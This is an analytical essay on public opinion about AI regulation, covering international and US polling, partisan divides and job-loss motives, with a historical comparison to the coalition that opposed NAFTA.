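Support for AI safety regulation might not follow the same course, since fear for one's job is not in itself a reason to want models tested for dangerous capabilities. But in the British experiment, people who used ChatGPT became more hopeful about their own prospects and less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity. They also wrote more about what ChatGPT couldn't do. If those limitations reassured them, more capable models could revive both worries.

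## What the public wants restricted, in seven countries and in the United States

Surveys of the general public find large majorities in favour of regulating AI. The reasons are less clear, because pollsters usually ask what the government should do but not how respondents expect AI to affect them personally. Support for banning advanced AI can also change from a minority to a majority depending on the choices a survey offers.

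### Safety against innovation

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents first rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.28.

They then ran a conjoint experiment in which each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and set either national or international rules.

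People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. Government authorship and international rules each added only about 3 points. In roughly 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. These figures imply that when the purposes differed, people picked safety about 61% of the time. When people rated each proposal separately, a safety purpose raised the rating by only 0.22 points on a seven-point scale.

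"Safety" here covers more than the severe harms that AI safety regulation is meant to prevent. Before the workplace pairs, respondents read that AI could replace many jobs, so some who chose safety may have wanted to protect employment. But safety mattered about as much in policing (12 points) as in the workplace, and slightly more in warfare (14 points), and respondents are unlikely to have chosen it in those areas because they feared losing a job.

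The preference for safety varied widely between countries:

| | Average agreement that AI requires regulation | Effect of a safety purpose on choice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21 |
| United States | 5.40 | 17 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9 |
| India | 4.77 | 3 (not significant) |
| China | 5.59 | 1 (not significant) |

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but they only barely preferred safety to innovation, so people can apparently want AI regulated without wanting it restricted. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about economic growth from technology. If so, concern for the country as a whole would make them less keen on restriction, though they may also expect to gain personally.

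On average, Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, but they may be divided by party. A May poll by Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

### Occupation and personal effects

People's occupations did not predict how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Compared with people outside the labour force, professionals and managers scored 0.08 lower, skilled non-manual workers 0.01 lower and manual workers 0.09 lower, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. People who saw AI as a risk to society scored 0.63 higher than those who saw it as an opportunity. Lundgren and Tallberg think the lack of occupational differences may mean that worry about lost jobs is widely shared.

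This is only weak evidence against self-interest, because the occupational groups are broad. Translators and surgeons are both professionals, for example, so opposite views among them could cancel out. The regression may also have the mediator problem, because it controlled for whether people saw AI as a risk to society.

Before each set of proposals, respondents also said whether AI in that area would affect them personally and, if so, whether the effect would be mainly positive or negative. Those who expected a negative effect preferred safety more strongly than those who expected a positive one.

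This could be self-interest, though not necessarily fear of losing a job, since an employee might instead expect closer monitoring or duller work. The same pattern appeared in policing and warfare, and someone who fears a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error has a personal motive but not a financial one. Or people who dislike AI may give gloomy answers to every question about it. The comparison did not hold constant what people thought AI would do to society, so it can't separate fear for oneself from fear for the country.

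In an earlier experiment that mentioned job loss directly, conducted in 2019, Ehret (2022, *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*) showed 932 people in Germany, Britain, India, Chile and China pairs of algorithms and asked which one the government should prohibit. The algorithms varied in the unemployment they would cause, the jobs they would create, and ethical features such as discrimination and the use of private data. Both the economic and ethical features strongly affected people's choices. But the most severe version threatened the jobs of both the respondent and people like them, so those who wanted to prohibit it could have been protecting themselves or their fellow workers.

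### Elites and everyone else

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The effect of a safety purpose was 8.5 points smaller among the elites, and their preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger.

Self-interest might explain the first difference, since well-paid professionals may expect AI to make them more productive or to raise the value of their investments. But part of the gap may come from the mix of countries. About 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample counted as high-income, compared with about 13% in Britain, Germany and the United States. The elite group therefore probably includes many people from India and China, where the preference for safety was weakest. Chinese respondents also had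 the strongest preference for government authority. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance, and they mention no adjustment for country.

### A study that compares the motives

In *New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, Grant, Green and Evans use their own surveys in Britain and the United States to compare how exposure to AI at work and concern about the nation affect policy preferences. The conference abstract does not report which mattered more.

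The design should help separate national concern from self-interest, because the national concerns include democracy as well as the economy and the labour market. A worker who wants AI regulated because it might corrupt elections is probably not thinking about her own wages. Comparing Britain with the United States is also useful, because Britain has a stronger tradition of government intervention. If exposed workers wanted regulation in Britain but not in the United States, it would suggest that people worried about their own jobs demand regulation only where they expect the government to act.

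Job exposure could still affect policy preferences by changing people's beliefs about the nation, so the study would need to report the effect of exposure both with and without controls for those beliefs.

### American polls on pace, control and standards

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 American adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow".

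About eight in ten respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. If 80% rated each of the first two goals this highly, at least 60% must have rated both this highly. But respondents rated each goal separately, so their answers don't show which one they would give up if they had to choose.

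"Human control" can also mean different things. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Someone thinking of decisions like these might want a workplace AI rule requiring a manager to approve every dismissal, while someone else might want developers to prove that they can shut down their most capable models.

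Pollsters at Quinnipiac University asked more directly about severe harm in a survey published on 30 September. They found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Most adults (86%) favoured requiring AI companies to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed.

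The end of that question mentions a downside, but most respondents probably didn't see it as one, since 77% in the same survey wanted companies to slow down or stop developing AI. Mentioning higher prices or lost jobs would have been a harder test of their support. Kuo and Gallego found that people in Europe became less supportive of restrictions when they read about economic costs.

Supporters of safety standards may also have different dangers in mind. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon would address the first worry, while testing whether it obeys a shutdown command would address the second.

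### How the alternatives change the answers

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, provides the clearest example of how answers depend on the alternatives. The institute recruited respondents from panels that people choose to join, so they may differ from other voters in ways that weighting doesn't correct. It is also an advocacy group that favours regulation. Its press release about another of its surveys, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), includes a call for "AI legislation now" from a representative of the AI Policy Network.

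Respondents chose between pairs of policies. Mandatory standards would require companies to build safeguards into their most advanced models, including protection against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. A ban would stop anyone from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The third policy was no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity.

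| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

In this survey, 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over standards. If everyone answered all three questions, at least 42% chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. These voters seem to have chosen the ban because they didn't want AI to go unregulated. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards instead of one without AI rules.

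None of the standards in the table concerns employment, so people who chose them were supporting AI safety regulation even if they also wanted to protect jobs. The institute's wording may have made the standards attractive, since few people would oppose protection against bioweapons. Support on its eight questions about federal oversight ranged from 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78%. Three statements about control drew even more support, with 86% agreeing, for example, that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads to them, so these higher figures don't necessarily mean that control is more popular than testing.

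Support for a pause also depends on how the question is asked. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports a September poll in which more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until guardrails are in place and to ban superintelligence. When Quinnipiac University offered four options on the pace of development, only 30% said companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Many people apparently accept a pause when they can only agree or disagree with one, but prefer a slowdown when that is an option.

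People answer differently about whether AI is harmful when they can choose a middle answer. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Gallup (2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, while 52% chose the middle answer, that it did equal amounts of both. Gallup also asked about society instead of daily life, which may explain part of the difference.

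### Before and after the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, warnings from AI researchers, including whistleblowers at leading companies, drew wide public attention. Comparing answers to identical questions asked before and after the warnings is the best way to tell whether they changed opinion.

The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March, to 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When Quinnipiac University repeated the question in September, the share was 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the warnings were about catastrophe, and people could take them seriously without changing their view of AI's effect on daily life.

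Two polls on the pace of AI also gave similar results, but the similarity is poor evidence that opinion was stable. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a February survey, 63% chose "too quickly", and in September 64% told AP-NORC "too fast". However, 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll expressed a view. Among people who expressed a view, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75% in February and 65% in September. This doesn't show that concern fell, because the samples and answer options differed.

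There is some evidence of a change in the other direction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in a survey from 18 to 21 September. This rise could have begun before the warnings, since several measures had already worsened. For example, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

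Americans' general concern about AI has changed less than their beliefs about jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 51% in August 2024. In the same period, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%. If beliefs about national job losses were the main source of general concern, that concern would probably have risen too. But the people who became pessimistic about jobs may already have been concerned about AI for other reasons.

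### What people want and why they want it

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, under human control and with protection for workers. People can share these goals for different reasons. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota quoted in Fortune, says his main concern is the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagines self-driving trucks running day and night on the highway, then brings up the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on people. Theusch has a financial reason to want workers protected, and he may also want AI under human control. Someone whose own job is not at risk could give a pollster the same answers.

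Fear of losing one's own job can explain only part of the support for protecting workers. About 80% of adults gave this high priority in September, but only 30% of employed people had told Quinnipiac University in March that they feared for their own jobs. If the 80% figure also holds for employed people, at least half of them gave protection high priority without fearing for their jobs, though some may have worried about their pay.

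It isn't clear whether older people are more worried about AI than younger people, because surveys with different questions and samples disagree. If they are, that would seem to count strongly against job-related self-interest, since most people over 65 have no job to lose. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But the AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over, and Gallup reports that attitudes worsened particularly among young adults.

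People may also want regulation because they distrust the companies that make AI. In a May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were trying to give themselves more power. In September, 74% told Quinnipiac University that they had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. Someone who objects to the companies' power might want outside safety checks even if her own job is secure and she expects AI to help the economy. Pollsters who ask only about jobs and growth would miss this sociotropic motive.

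Support for a goal also doesn't show how much people care about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Extinction would harm these voters as well as the country, so in principle they had both a personal and a national reason to put AI first. They may have thought the danger was distant, or that politicians could do nothing about it. A politician who promised AI safety regulation before the September warnings could have gained few votes from it, even if most voters approved.

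## Whether political parties could divide the public over AI

Most supporters of both American parties want AI regulated, but that agreement may not last. Trade became a partisan issue once Donald Trump campaigned on it, and AI could too. Many people would then take their view of AI from their party, so neither their own jobs nor their idea of what is good for the country would explain that view well. Workers afraid for their jobs and people afraid of dangerous models might also end up in opposing parties, which would make an alliance between them harder.

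### AI compared with offshoring

In November 2023, political scientists Magistro, Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians about generative AI. Their conjoint experiment, reported in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, compared it with offshoring. Respondents read scenarios in which one or the other changed both employment and prices, for example by cutting jobs and making goods cheaper, or by creating jobs and raising prices. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* reports that there were more than 81 scenarios.

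In every scenario, respondents reacted at least as strongly to prices as to jobs. The comparison depends on the size of the changes, since a large price cut would presumably outweigh the loss of a few jobs. But the result fits Kuo and Gallego's finding that Europeans supported restrictions less after reading about economic costs.

Either self-interest or concern for the nation could explain the reaction to prices. Cheaper goods help almost every household, while most people keep their jobs in any one round of layoffs, so people thinking only of their own budgets might well care more about prices. People who judge the national economy by inflation would react the same way. In either case, a party defending AI could promise lower prices, and its opponents would gain by showing that AI makes something more expensive.

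On average, people preferred AI to offshoring. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) similarly reports that Americans were more likely to favour authoritarian leaders when jobs moved overseas than when jobs were automated. One reason may be the preference for compatriots that Mutz and Kim found in attitudes to trade, since offshoring gives an American's job to a foreigner and AI does not.

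Democrats had the strongest preference for AI. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) describes Democrats as generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers, while Republicans were more sceptical when it threatened jobs. If these differences had lasted, Republican politicians would have had more to gain from campaigning against AI's effect on employment.

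The parties' supporters agreed more about what the government should do. In both countries, supporters of every party ranked retraining first, then more regulatory oversight, then a larger safety net. However, Magistro points out that "retraining" could mean teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI can't easily do, so voters who favour retraining may want different programmes.

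### What people think AI does to workers

Respondents to the same survey said what they expected AI to do to prices, product quality and employment, and whether they expected it to complement workers or replace them. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, later published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues used 6,056 people's answers to sort the public into groups.

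They did this with latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden groups in answers to many questions. Suppose half of respondents expect AI to cut wages and half expect it to cut hiring. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 25% of people would hold both. If 40% hold both and 40% hold neither, the sample looks more like a mixture of pessimists and optimists. The method estimates how large each group is and how likely each person is to belong to it. Researchers decide how many groups to use and what to call them, so the groups usually make people's views look more uniform than they are.

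Magistro (2026) lists four groups in *Mapping the Mindsets*. "Complementers" think AI will make workers more capable, and "Substituters" think it will replace them. "Skeptics" doubt that it will have the effects people predict, and "Uncertains" don't know what to expect. Substituters and Complementers were the two main groups, with Substituters slightly larger.

These beliefs predicted which policies people wanted. Substituters were more likely to favour policies that delay job loss, including taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers preferred policies that help workers adapt, through education, retraining or social insurance. Apart from the limits on immigration, the two sets of policies roughly match the choice between restriction and compensation. Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic.

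The result for immigration complicates Wu's argument that workers threatened by machines blame foreigners by mistake. Substituters believe that AI replaces workers, and they still want fewer immigrants. They may think that if AI leaves fewer jobs, Americans should have less competition for them. Or many of them may have already opposed immigration because they were Republicans, in which case their beliefs about AI had little effect on that view. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

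Being a Substituter doesn't imply a pocketbook motive either. The questions were about the economy, so a nurse with a secure job could be a Substituter because she expects AI to replace office workers. People's own jobs may have shaped their view of the economy, as in the surveys on trade, but their party may have shaped it too.

Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions. But politicians may not share the public's fears. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought that technology complements workers, and they favoured long-term policies. Citizens were more likely to think that it replaces workers, and to want protection from short-term harm. These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the two groups' make-up.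 Politicians were more sceptical of technology's benefits in places highly exposed to earlier automation, so more of them might take up the public's worries if AI visibly eliminated jobs where they live.

### How people react to a politician's message

In a 2024 experiment in three countries, Battiston and colleagues tested whether political messages would divide people. A pessimistic statement from an invented politician raised demand for government intervention, and an optimistic one lowered it. Other respondents read a balanced statement with promises to both promote the technology and protect workers.

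Respondents could then choose one of three petitions, each matching one of the three statements, or decline to sign any. In the group that had read no statement, 45% were willing to sign one. Of the whole group, 17% chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one.

The optimistic statement reduced the share willing to sign by 3 percentage points, and the balanced statement by 3.5. The pessimistic statement had no detectable effect on willingness to sign, although it had raised demand for intervention. A warning about AI could therefore persuade people that politicians should act without making them more willing to press for action.

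The political messages mostly weakened people's existing views, rather than strengthening them and so polarising people. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were already pessimistic, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. Among people who chose a petition, those who had read an optimistic or balanced statement were more likely than the control group to choose the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues call this a fall in polarisation.

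Their measure, however, counts how many people choose an extreme petition, which does not show whether the parties are moving apart. Suppose that among 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 40 in each party choose the optimistic petition, 40 the pessimistic one and 20 the balanced one. After a campaign, 50 Democrats choose the pessimistic petition, 50 Republicans choose the optimistic one, and everyone else chooses the balanced one. The number choosing an extreme petition has fallen from 160 to 100, so polarisation is lower by this measure, even though the parties now disagree more than they did before the campaign.

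The invented politician also had no party, and no participant read two politicians arguing with each other. People on the left and right reacted similarly, but they might not have if they had known the message came from a party they disliked. The experiment shows that arguments about AI do not by themselves divide people, but it didn't test what happens when party leaders make those arguments.

Even without party labels, the statements increased polarisation in some groups: people in occupations highly exposed to AI, people over 65, people who disliked technology, and people not in work, education or training. The result for exposed workers resembles the reactions to the ChatGPT video, which made some workers more fearful and others more hopeful. The researchers compared many groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But self-interest could make exposed workers easier to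 divide than other people.

### How strongly people feel

Across the whole sample, about 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition. About 3% (around 340 people) did, or one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

Some people who didn't sign may still have cared about the issue. The polling company allowed a link to the petition only on the last screen of the survey, when many respondents were presumably ready to stop. Others may not have wanted their names on a public website, although the researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition to make real signers feel less conspicuous. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether any statement affected actual signing.

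Still, signing a petition takes only a minute or two, whereas changing one's vote over AI means giving up something else the voter wants. Most of the support for intervention in 2024 was probably too weak to affect an election. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate of signing across the American population would produce 6.8 million signatures, but only if an organiser put the petition in front of everyone. A small group may have cared a good deal, and most of its members wanted either a balance or protection for workers.

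The researchers think this helps explain why politicians had said so little about AI. Populist parties look for issues on which voters take extreme positions, but most people's positions on AI were moderate. It was also unclear who would gain and lose from the technology, so parties didn't know which voters to appeal to.

### When a difference in jobs looks like a difference in party

Parties could also appear to disagree about AI because their supporters do different work. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, examined this with a Gallup panel of American workers from 2024 and 2025. Late in 2025, 27.8% of Democrats used AI at work at least a few times a week, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. Democrats' jobs were also slightly more exposed to AI, with an average score of 0.459 against 0.433 for Republicans. Earlier research on trade and robots had generally found greater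 exposure in areas that vote Republican.

Education explains most of the partisan gap in AI use. In the sample, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans. Over the whole period, Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, but among people with the same level of education, the gap was 0.8 points and not distinguishable from zero. When Bloom and Makridis also held occupation, industry and personal characteristics constant, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to use AI frequently. The gap in exposure also disappeared once they controlled for industry and education.

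This kind of sorting could make people's concern for their own jobs look partisan. Suppose that 70% of workers in jobs exposed to AI want it restricted, compared with 30% of other workers, regardless of which party they support.

| | 100 Democrats | 100 Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| In exposed jobs | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, want restriction | 42 | 28 |
| In other jobs | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, want restriction | 12 | 18 |
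| All who want restriction | 54 | 46 |

A poll would show an eight-point gap between the parties, even though party has no effect on anyone's view. A campaigner who attributed the gap to ideology might not try to win over Republicans, although Republicans whose jobs are exposed to AI are just as likely to want restrictions as Democrats whose jobs are exposed.

The two parties' supporters have jobs too similar in AI exposure for it to divide them much. The gap in exposure was only 0.18 standard deviations. Even if a rise of one standard deviation made workers ten percentage points more likely to want restriction, a large effect by the standards of the research on exposure, the parties would differ by less than two points, so a much bigger gap must have another cause.

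Fear of job loss also differed little between the parties at first. In 2024 and 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it at least somewhat likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a revised version of the paper, Bloom and Makridis report that a gap of 4.2 points had emerged by early 2026. They suggest that Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs may be diverging faster than differences in their work can explain.

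If so, subjective risk has become a less reliable sign of a pocketbook motive. A worker who hears her party's leaders warn about AI may start to fear for her job even though nothing at work has changed. She would then want restriction partly out of self-interest, but a worker in the same job who supported the other party might not.

### American voters in 2026

Recent polls no longer show the pattern of 2023, when Democrats were relaxed about AI and Republicans were wary. The table combines an April poll of 2,840 voters, from Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), with the September AP-NORC poll that Labow describes.

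| Share who agree (%) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (September) | 76 | 54 |
| AI needs significant government regulation (April) | 65 | 54 |
| AI will increase unemployment (April) | 81 | 74 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its harms (April) | 43 | 53 |

Democrats were more worried on all four questions. None of these questions repeats one from 2023, so the answers don't measure how far opinion has moved, but Democrats can no longer be described as the party at ease with AI. The finding that Substituters lean Republican is probably also out of date, because slightly more Democrats than Republicans now expect AI to raise unemployment.

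Differences in education can't explain why Democrats view AI less favourably than Republicans do. In the April poll, 54% of college graduates thought its benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 43% of people with no more than a high-school education. More Democrats than Republicans have degrees, so education alone should make Democrats a few points more favourable, but they were ten points less favourable.

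Partisanship is a more likely cause. Between the two periods, Trump returned to office and promoted rapid AI development, which may have turned Democrats against it. If Democrats are mainly reacting to Trump himself, some of their concern could fade under a president they like. But they may also be reacting to his policies, because people who want the government to control a technology have more reason to worry when the government chooses not to.

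There is less evidence that Trump has brought Republican voters round to his own position. He opposes slowing AI down because he fears that doing so would give China an advantage, yet 54% of Republicans said in September that it was developing too fast. In April, Republicans were about as likely as independents to want significant regulation (54% against 53%), while Democrats differed from both. Brookings, a think tank, wrote before the November elections that broad surveys showed mixed or unclear differences between voters. It cited one survey that found demand for regulation in both parties, with Democrats leaning more towards intervention.

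In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to protecting workers, keeping AI under human control and promoting innovation. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment. These differences are mostly about what is good for the country, so voters who judge AI policy by its effect on the country could still take opposite sides. A rule presented as protection for workers would probably divide them less than one that opponents could say helps China.

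Voters also haven't settled on a party to handle the issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September poll in which 42% trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, people could reject both parties, and 39% did, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Many people who pick a party when asked to choose may have little confidence in it.

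### What the parties are offering

Politicians are no longer as quiet about AI as Battiston and colleagues found them in 2024. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), they plan to introduce bills to protect consumers from electricity costs linked to data centres, require independent testing of advanced AI systems, and clarify when companies are liable for harm. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, is preparing bills on testing and liability. Her article *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) argues that voters backed such rules in the midterm elections. That may be true, but people had many other reasons to vote for Democrats.

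None of these bills is meant to protect jobs, although job loss worries voters in both parties. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expected Democrats to campaign against AI and large technology companies over employment, and Republicans to respond by emphasizing growth in manual jobs. So far, the Democrats' plans combine AI safety regulation with an appeal to a different pocketbook concern, the cost of electricity. That may be a sensible strategy if people care about prices at least as much as jobs, as participants did in the conjoint experiment.

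Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, though other Republicans don't all oppose them. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, recount how Republican leaders twice failed to get Congress to block state regulation of AI. If Trump vetoed mandatory rules, Democrats would need some Republican votes to override him, because an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Republican members might be easier to win over if voters did not come to see testing as a Democratic cause. Republican voters who want AI to slow down have not yet had to choose between that view and their party, but a party-line vote in Congress could force them to.

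## The coalition against trade agreements, from NAFTA to the USMCA

The fate of AI bills will also depend on unions and campaigning organisations, which may back the same bill for different reasons. American trade politics shows how durable such alliances are. Since the early 1990s, unions trying to protect jobs have opposed trade agreements alongside environmental and consumer groups trying to protect laws in their areas. Presidents have responded by offering concessions to some of these groups, with mixed success.

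### Who opposed NAFTA

NAFTA removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico over 15 years, starting in January 1994. President George H. W. Bush signed it in December 1992, but his successor, Bill Clinton, had to get it through Congress. The Senate Finance Committee's *NAFTA and Related Side Agreements* (1994) is a transcript of hearings in September 1993 at which several opponents explained why they opposed the agreement.

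Thomas Donahue, speaking for the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, argued that NAFTA was really about investment and that firms would move to Mexico for its low wages. About 2,200 plants near the border already employed more than 520,000 Mexicans. He also cited a survey in which 55% of executives at large manufacturers thought they were at least somewhat likely to shift some production to Mexico if NAFTA passed. The committee's chairman said that American unions had not opposed a specific trade agreement in half a century.

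Lori Wallach of Public Citizen, a consumer group, represented a coalition of 70 labour, farm, environmental, consumer, civil rights and religious organisations. She worried mainly that Canada or Mexico could use NAFTA to challenge American laws. The United States enforces many of its protections by refusing imports, such as food with too much pesticide or fish caught in drift nets. Under NAFTA, a panel of five trade officials would hear a challenge to such a law. If the panel ruled against the law, the United States would have to stop applying it to imports or pay a penalty. In 1991 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade rules of the time, had already ruled against an American ban on tuna caught by methods that kill dolphins.

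Nationalists opposed NAFTA too. Ross Perot, a billionaire who had run for president in 1992, predicted a "giant sucking sound" as jobs went to Mexico. Some on the left did not want to ally with him. The Nation's *November 17, 1993* reprints one opponent's plea for a movement offering an alternative to Perot and to Pat Buchanan, a conservative who had challenged Bush for the Republican nomination.

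### What the side agreements changed

During his campaign, Clinton had promised to support NAFTA only if it came with further agreements to protect workers, the environment and threatened industries. Negotiators finished these in August 1993.

The labour agreement did not satisfy the AFL-CIO. It covered only persistent failures to enforce a narrow set of standards, and it offered no remedy for violations of the right to organise, bargain collectively or strike. Donahue said that enforcement could take more than 1,225 days. He quoted Mexico's chief negotiator, who had assured the Mexican Congress that the process was very unlikely ever to lead to sanctions.

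The environmental agreement set up a commission of the three governments to hear complaints that one of them was not enforcing its own environmental laws. In May, seven national environmental groups had listed their conditions for endorsing NAFTA. Mary Kelly, an environmental lawyer, compared these conditions with the final text in *Review of the NAFTA Environmental Side Agreement*. The groups had wanted the commission's staff to investigate complaints independently and publish what they found. Under the final text, the staff could only compile a factual record, and needed the votes of two of the three governments both to begin it and to publish it.

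Five of the seven groups endorsed NAFTA anyway. According to Animal People's *Animal and habitat protection groups split on North American Free Trade Agreement* (1993), another of the seven, Defenders of Wildlife, joined the Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace in opposing it.

Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund, which endorsed NAFTA, told the senators that environmentalists on both sides had the same goals but "a difference of tactics". Opponents hoped rejecting NAFTA would lead to a better agreement, but Krupp thought this unlikely. He argued that without NAFTA, pollution along the border would get worse and American laws would still be open to challenge under GATT. NAFTA at least required the country challenging a law to prove its case.

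The groups' political ties may also have influenced them. Animal People points out that many groups supporting NAFTA had former staff in the Clinton administration, while many opposing it had worked with unions for years.

The side agreements also risked losing votes for NAFTA. In *Assessing the NAFTA Side Agreements*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Smith (1993) complained that the agreements were driving away supporters of free markets.

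### Seventeen votes

The House of Representatives approved NAFTA on 17 November 1993 by 234 votes to 200, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 575*. Republicans voted 132 to 43 in favour, Democrats voted 156 to 102 against, and the one independent voted against.

NAFTA would have failed in the House if 17 supporters had switched sides. The vote would then have been 217 to 217, and a tie defeats a bill under a House rule that dates from 1789 and still appears in *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. With 16 switches, NAFTA would still have passed, 218 to 216.

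The opponents were probably a little further from winning than the vote count suggests. The Los Angeles Times' *House Passes NAFTA, 234-200* (1993) reports that the result was no longer in doubt when the debate began. Some members may have felt free to vote no because NAFTA would pass without their votes.

A week or so earlier, however, the administration had been about 30 votes short, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *NAFTA Final Approval Assured in Wake of House Vote* (1993). It made up the difference partly by bargaining with individual members. The Christian Science Monitor's *Wheeling and Dealing Led to NAFTA Victory* describes protections for citrus, sugar, winter vegetables and wheat, meant to win over members from Florida, Louisiana and Oklahoma. One Florida Republican agreed to vote yes after Mexico promised to extradite a man accused of raping a child. Donahue blamed the defeat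 on "an orgy of deal-making".

### When a member will take a separate deal

A coalition member will usually refuse a separate deal as long as the joint goal is worth more to it than the best concession it can get alone. Both values depend on how likely each outcome is.

Suppose defeating a trade agreement is worth 100 points to a group. The chance of defeat is 40% if the group stays in the coalition and 30% if it leaves. The group gets a concession only if it leaves and the agreement passes. Staying is worth 40 points on average. Leaving is worth 30 points plus 70% of the concession's value, so the group does better by leaving if the concession is worth more than about 14 points.

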